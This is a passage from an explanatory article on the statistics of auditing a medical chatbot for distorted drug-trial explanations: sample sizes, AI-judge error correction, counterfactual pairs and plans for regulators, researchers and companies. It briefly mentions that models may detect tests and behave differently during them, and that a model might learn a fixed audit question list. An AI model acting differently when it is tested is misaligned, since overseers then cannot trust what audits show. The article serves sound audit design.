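Each extra answer per user reduces the number of users needed by less than the one before, and even with unlimited answers the auditor would need about 53 users per group. The correlation of 0.05 between a user's answers is an assumption, and the auditor should estimate it in a pilot study. If it were 0.2, 20 answers per user would require 254 users per group instead of 103. Morosini and colleagues dealt with the same problem on X by treating an account's results from different days as correlated when they calculated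 margins of error.

If all 2,060 answers concern the stroke trial, the result applies only to that trial. Suppose the gap between doctors and patients averages three points over all drugs, but varies from drug to drug with a standard deviation of five points. An auditor who studied one drug could easily find no gap, or one of eight points. With 25 drugs chosen at random, variation between drugs would give the average a standard error of one point. Asking about many trials a few times each is therefore better than asking about one trial many times.

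The wording of test requests should vary as well. A doctor might ask for the number needed to treat, while a patient might ask whether the pills are worth it. The requests have to resemble ordinary use because models can detect tests and may behave differently during them.

Repeating the same question for the same user measures how much the chatbot's answers vary from one repeat to the next. The auditor needs this measurement to say that one particular user gets worse answers. For comparing groups, two answers to each question are usually enough to check this variation, and the rest of the budget should go to more users and more trials.

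### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the calculations have assumed that the auditor recognises every distortion. An AI judge doesn't. Suppose it catches 80% of the distorted explanations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the faithful ones (its specificity). The rate it reports is

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The judge's errors make a true rate of 5% appear as 8.75% and a true rate of 8% appear as 11%. At the lower rate, more than half of the explanations the judge flags are faithful. The gap between the groups shrinks from 3 points to 2.25, so the auditor needs about 2,750 independent answers per group instead of 1,056. With 20 answers per user and the same correlation of 0.05 between the judge's verdicts, the requirement rises to about 5,370 answers from 269 users per group.

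A judge that is less accurate for one group does more damage. Suppose the chatbot distorts 5% of explanations for doctors and for patients alike, but the judge passes only 92% of the faithful explanations for patients because it mistakes plain wording for an error. The judge will then report distortion rates of 8.75% for doctors and 11.6% for patients. With 2,750 answers per group, the auditor would find a statistically significant gap about 94% of the time, although the true rates are equal. A larger sample would make this false finding even more likely.

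If the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the doctors this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 5%. For the patients, with the lower specificity, it gives (0.116 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.72, also 5%. The auditor has to use each group's own figures. Applying the doctors' 95% specificity to the patients would give the patients a corrected rate of 8.8% and widen the false gap from about 2.9 points to 3.8.

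Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to AI judges and calculate the uncertainty from having people check only a limited number of texts, which can be large. If people check 200 faithful explanations and the judge passes 190 of them, its specificity is 95%, plus or minus three points. That uncertainty alone would give a corrected rate of 5% a margin of error of almost four points, by the formula in their paper.

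Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten correct and ten incorrect texts in a pilot, then using the results to decide how many more of each to check. For the judge described here, the best mix is about ten faithful explanations for every distorted one, because faithful explanations are so common that a small error in specificity matters more than a large error in sensitivity.

The judge should also not know which group a text is for. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) removed the labels showing which of two responses had used a memory and shuffled their order, and its judge gave the same verdict in 95% of 200 cases. The ten changes split evenly, so the labels hadn't favoured either kind of response. But at a distortion rate of 5%, one would expect only ten distortions in 200 texts, so ten changed verdicts could still affect an audit's result. Since hiding the labels takes almost no effort,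 there is little reason to risk such errors.

### Adding human checks to the judge's verdicts

Another way to correct the judge is prediction-powered inference. The judge rates a large sample, and people check a smaller random sample that the judge has also rated. The smaller sample shows how far off the judge is on average, and the auditor subtracts this error:

corrected rate = judge's rate in the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate in the checked sample)

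Suppose the judge flags 11.0% of 20,000 explanations for patients. In a sample of 1,000 that people also check, it flags 11.4% and they find distortions in 8.3%. The judge's rate is 3.1 points too high, so the corrected rate for all 20,000 is 7.9%.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also describe a tuned version that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when the judge is less reliable. Their formulas show how many explanations people would have to check in each group to tell 5% from 8%, if the judge rated a practically unlimited number.

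| Method | Judge with 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Judge with 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks only | 1,056 | 1,056 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,020 | 220 |
| Tuned version | 650 | 200 |

The weaker judge saves almost no human work with the basic method, even though it is right about 94% of the time. Distortions are rare, so its false alarms far outnumber them. If its specificity fell to 92% for both groups, the basic method would need about 1,460 human checks per group, more than with no judge. The tuned version avoids this, and an auditor with a mediocre judge should always use it. A better judge reduces the human work by about four-fifths.

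Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the checked texts differ from the rest, while the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased. This matters if, for example, an auditor reuses human labels from last year, when the chatbot made more errors. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still work if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. But both methods can be biased if the judge makes more errors on this year's style of writing. The auditor can avoid the problem by drawing the human-checked sample at random from the explanations under test, separately for each group.

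*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested the correction in simulations with no true difference. Ordinary tests on the judge's raw scores produced false positives, while tests with the correction kept the error rate at the intended level, even when the judge was both biased and erratic. The paper's software does not report statistics for an AI judge with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is much too low for rare distortions. If the true rate is 5%, a random sample of 15 explanations contains no distortions 46% of the time.

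All of this treats the human verdict as the truth, although people often disagree about faithfulness. Two people should judge each checked explanation independently, with a third settling disagreements, and the auditor should report how often the first two disagreed. If two careful readers disagree about 10% of the explanations, a gap of three points depends heavily on how the third reader decides.

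### Small groups and the overall rate

To learn about a small group, such as people with kidney disease, the auditor can divide the explanations into groups, or strata, and sample each separately. In this invented example, the auditor reads 1,000 explanations from each of three groups.

| Group | Share of real explanations | Explanations sampled | Distortion rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
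| Patients without kidney disease | 90% | 1,000 | 8% | 7.20% |
| Doctors | 9% | 1,000 | 5% | 0.45% |
| Patients with kidney disease | 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 0.20% |

The simple average of the three rates is 11%, but this overstates the problem because most explanations go to people in the first group. Adding up the last column gives the rate in real use, 7.85%.

An ordinary random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 explanations for people with kidney disease, and their distortion rate of 20% would have a margin of error of 14 points. Sampling 1,000 explanations from that group reduces the margin to 2.5 points, but increases the margin for the overall rate from about 1.0 point to 1.5. That is a good trade for an auditor who cares about the worst-served group. The overall rate is also a poor incentive for the company. As the last column shows, halving the distortion rate for people with kidney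 disease would lower the overall rate by only a tenth of a point.

Weighting works only if the auditor knows each group's share of users. A company can count its users, but an outside researcher has to rely on other sources. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined data donated by more than 1,200 ChatGPT users and found saved memories for 766. An audit in which every invented user had memories would therefore give too much weight to people with memories. But donors may differ from other users, so a researcher who can't find reliable shares should report the rate for each group and leave out the overall rate.

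Weighting also can't correct the bias in a sample of volunteers. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish probability sampling, which selects people at random, from convenience sampling, which takes whoever is easiest to reach. If people with sensitive memories refuse to join a study, an auditor can give more weight to the few who do join, but those few may differ from the people who refused. Tripling the number of volunteers would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias.

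### Pairs that differ in one detail

Random samples of real explanations can show whether patients get worse explanations than doctors, but not why. Patients may ask harder questions, for example. Counterfactual pairs hold the question fixed. An auditor sends each request twice, once with a doctor's profile and once with a patient's. This design can also need fewer answers than random sampling to detect a difference.

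| | Patient's version distorted | Patient's version faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's version distorted | 4% of pairs | 1% of pairs |
| Doctor's version faithful | 4% of pairs | 91% of pairs |

The failure rates are again 5% and 8%, but both versions usually fail on the same hard questions. Only pairs in which exactly one version fails count towards the comparison. These make up 5% of pairs, so the auditor needs about 435 pairs, or 870 answers, compared with 2,112 for two separate samples. If the errors in the two versions were unrelated, the auditor would need about 1,060 pairs, which is no fewer answers than with separate samples. A pilot study of 100 pairs would show roughly which case is closer to the truth.

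*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, shows how much an auditor can keep constant. The researchers asked a model questions about US elections, giving it either no memory of the user (the control condition) or a one-line memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." The instructions, date and search results stayed the same. The memory appeared just before the question in every request, and the model could not change it.

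Fixing the search results makes it clear that the memory caused any difference in the answers. But it also removes one way a chatbot tailors its explanations, since the chatbot might search for different pages for a Republican. An auditor who wants to measure the difference with and without this effect can run the pairs once with live search and once with fixed results.

A single line is also much shorter than most real memories. *Remembered as Brief* tested Gemini with a stored preference by itself and with the same preference buried in a long memory. Gemini left critical information out of 64% of answers with the preference alone and 63% with it buried, compared with 16% with no memory. Although the first two rates are nearly equal, the preference had less effect when it was buried. A long memory without the preference already raised the rate to 40%, so the preference accounted for only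 23 of the 47 extra points in the buried condition.

### Comparing many groups

An auditor who compares 20 groups of patients with the doctors, using the usual 5% threshold for each comparison, has up to a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap even if none exists. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowers the threshold to 0.25%, and distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 8% then takes about 2,010 answers per group instead of 1,056.

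The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among everything the auditor reports, and it works as follows:

1. The auditor lists the p-values of all the comparisons from smallest to largest.
2. Each p-value gets its own threshold, which is its position in the list divided by the number of comparisons, times 5%. With 20 comparisons, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on.
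3. The auditor finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and reports that comparison and all those above it.

If the four smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest were above 0.05, an auditor using this procedure would report three gaps. With Bonferroni the auditor would report only one, and with no correction, four. Morosini and colleagues also applied this procedure to their results on X.

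Bonferroni is better when a single false accusation would do serious harm, for example when a regulator may impose a fine. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a company that is deciding which problems to investigate next, because a false lead only wastes some time. With either method, the auditor has to write down the groups before looking at the results. An auditor who tries 200 combinations of age, language and illness and reports the 20 most interesting still has to correct for all 200 comparisons.

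The rate observed in the worst-looking group tends to overstate that group's true rate, because chance partly determines which group looks worst. The auditor can avoid this bias by splitting the sample at random, using one half to pick the worst-looking group and the other half to estimate its rate. If all the groups actually had the same rate, the estimate from the second half would usually be close to it.

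### Sampling again after an update

An estimate applies to the model that wrote the explanations, and a company may replace that model within months. In an unusually thorough response to this problem, researchers put a survey of more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 (*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, 2025). Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time.

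Daily testing on that scale is affordable only if software can score the answers. A cheaper plan is to run a full audit once and then take a small sample every month. Suppose the full audit put the distortion rate at 5%. A monthly sample of 300 independent explanations would detect a rise to 10% about nine times in ten, but a rise to 8% only a little more than half the time. The auditor should repeat the full audit before concluding from a high monthly figure that distortion has risen, because one of a year's twelve tests may well look high by chance.

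Some questions should stay the same each month so that the auditor can compare the old and new models on identical requests. But a company could train its model on a fixed list, deliberately or not, so the auditor should keep the list private and add new questions each time. If the rate falls on the old questions but stays the same on the new ones, the model has probably learned the old questions.

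The judge has to stay the same too, or the auditor has to rerate the old explanations with the new judge. If the judge's specificity rose from 95% to 97% while the chatbot's true rate stayed at 5%, the reported rate would fall from 8.75% to 6.85%, and the company could mistake this for an improvement in the chatbot.

### Searching for failures

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare faults. An adaptive search chooses each new test based on the faults already found. If a chatbot leaves out dizziness as a side effect when a patient mentions a fall and wants a one-line answer, the auditor tries other patients who have fallen, other short formats and other side effects. An AI model can write thousands of these variations.

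Suppose the chatbot distorts 1% of ordinary explanations but 40% of explanations for people who have fallen and want a one-line answer, and that these people account for one conversation in 200. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about five of theirs. About two of those would contain distorted explanations, which would be hard to notice among about ten distortions of other kinds. An adaptive search might find the pattern after 50 tests and use the next 500 to examine it, which would yield about 200 distortions.

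The auditor went looking for failures, so the 36% doesn't estimate how often users encounter distortions. In real use, the pattern accounts for distortions in 0.2% of all explanations, because it occurs in one conversation in 200 and 40% of the explanations in those conversations are distorted. A company could just as easily make the opposite mistake, by finding a distortion rate of about 1% in a random sample and concluding that the chatbot has no serious faults.

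The two methods work best in sequence. The search identifies a type of user for whom the chatbot often fails, and the auditor makes that type a separate group in the next random sample. The new sample shows how often the failure occurs for real users of this type and how many such users there are. The auditor has to estimate the rate from new explanations, since the ones from the search would exaggerate it.

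### A plan for a regulator

A regulator that can demand a company's records doesn't need volunteers or invented users. It could proceed as follows:

1. Pick 40 drug trials at random, giving a greater chance to those that users ask about more often, and list the facts that each kind of reader needs.
2. Obtain a list of every explanation of those trials from one month, and draw about 35 per trial for doctors, for patients without kidney disease and for patients with it, with no more than one from any user.
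3. Have people read all of them, without an AI judge.
4. Compare the three groups with each other, using Bonferroni.

Three comparisons at 80% power take about 1,410 explanations per group, or 4,230 in total. If each takes ten minutes, that is about 705 hours, or a little over four weeks for four people. A second reader for every explanation would double the hours. That is still a modest amount of work for an audit of a service with tens of millions of users, and the company couldn't blame the findings on an unreliable judge. The samples would have to be somewhat larger if the gap varied a lot between trials. For a rare group, the regulator might have to combine several months of explanations to get enough.

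Morosini and colleagues also suggest that regulators could run a standard set of simulated users to produce reproducible evidence. For a chatbot, this could be the monthly check between full audits. The regulator could publish the method and results while keeping the profiles and questions secret.

### A plan for a researcher

A university researcher usually has little money and no access to the explanations other people receive. The best plan is probably to combine counterfactual pairs with a small field audit, since each detects some of what the other misses.

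The researcher could choose 20 trials and send the consumer product 22 pairs of requests about each, for a total of 440 pairs. That is enough to detect a three-point gap if the two versions tend to fail on the same questions. The profiles should be realistic in length and content. Garimella's donated data contain 12,112 unique memories, about 16 for each user who had any. A researcher could model invented memories on a collection like this without copying anyone's details. Within each pair, the memories need to be the same length.

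For the field audit, 104 doctors and 104 patients could each ask five questions in their own accounts. If the within-user correlation is 0.05, their 1,040 answers would be enough to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate, but not from an 8% rate. The Princeton researchers recruited 160 people for their audit, so 208 is a realistic target, although doctors would be harder to find.

The two parts together produce 1,920 explanations. At ten minutes each, two research assistants could read them all in four weeks. A three-point gap in the pairs would be consistent with no significant gap in the field audit, which is too small to detect a difference of that size. If the field audit showed a ten-point gap and the pairs showed none, the gap would probably come from something the profiles lacked, such as the way patients phrase their questions.

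### A plan for a company

A company can compare many more groups, because it has all the explanations and can run an AI judge on as many as it likes. Its main constraint is human checking. Suppose it compares 20 small groups with everyone else, applies a Bonferroni correction and wants to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 8% in each comparison. With the weaker judge and the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, people would have to check about 1,230 explanations for each of the 21 groups, which would take about 4,300 hours. With the better judge, they would check about 375 per group, which would take about 1,300 hours. Improving the judge first would save the company about 3,000 hours per audit.

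The audit should begin before launch with an adaptive search. Morosini and colleagues propose that platforms test algorithm changes on simulated users in a closed environment before release, and a company could do the same with a new model or memory system. It could then replay a random sample of real requests through both the old and new models, with users' permission for sensitive ones. If the new model distorted more explanations for any group, the company could delay the launch or keep the old model for that group.

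After launch, the company should randomly sample the explanations it sends to users, because people will use the new model in ways the old requests don't cover. For each group, it should publish the number of explanations sampled, the number the judge flagged and the results of the human checks. Outsiders could then redo the correction and see, for example, whether a low rate for patients depends on a judge that misses a third of their distortions.
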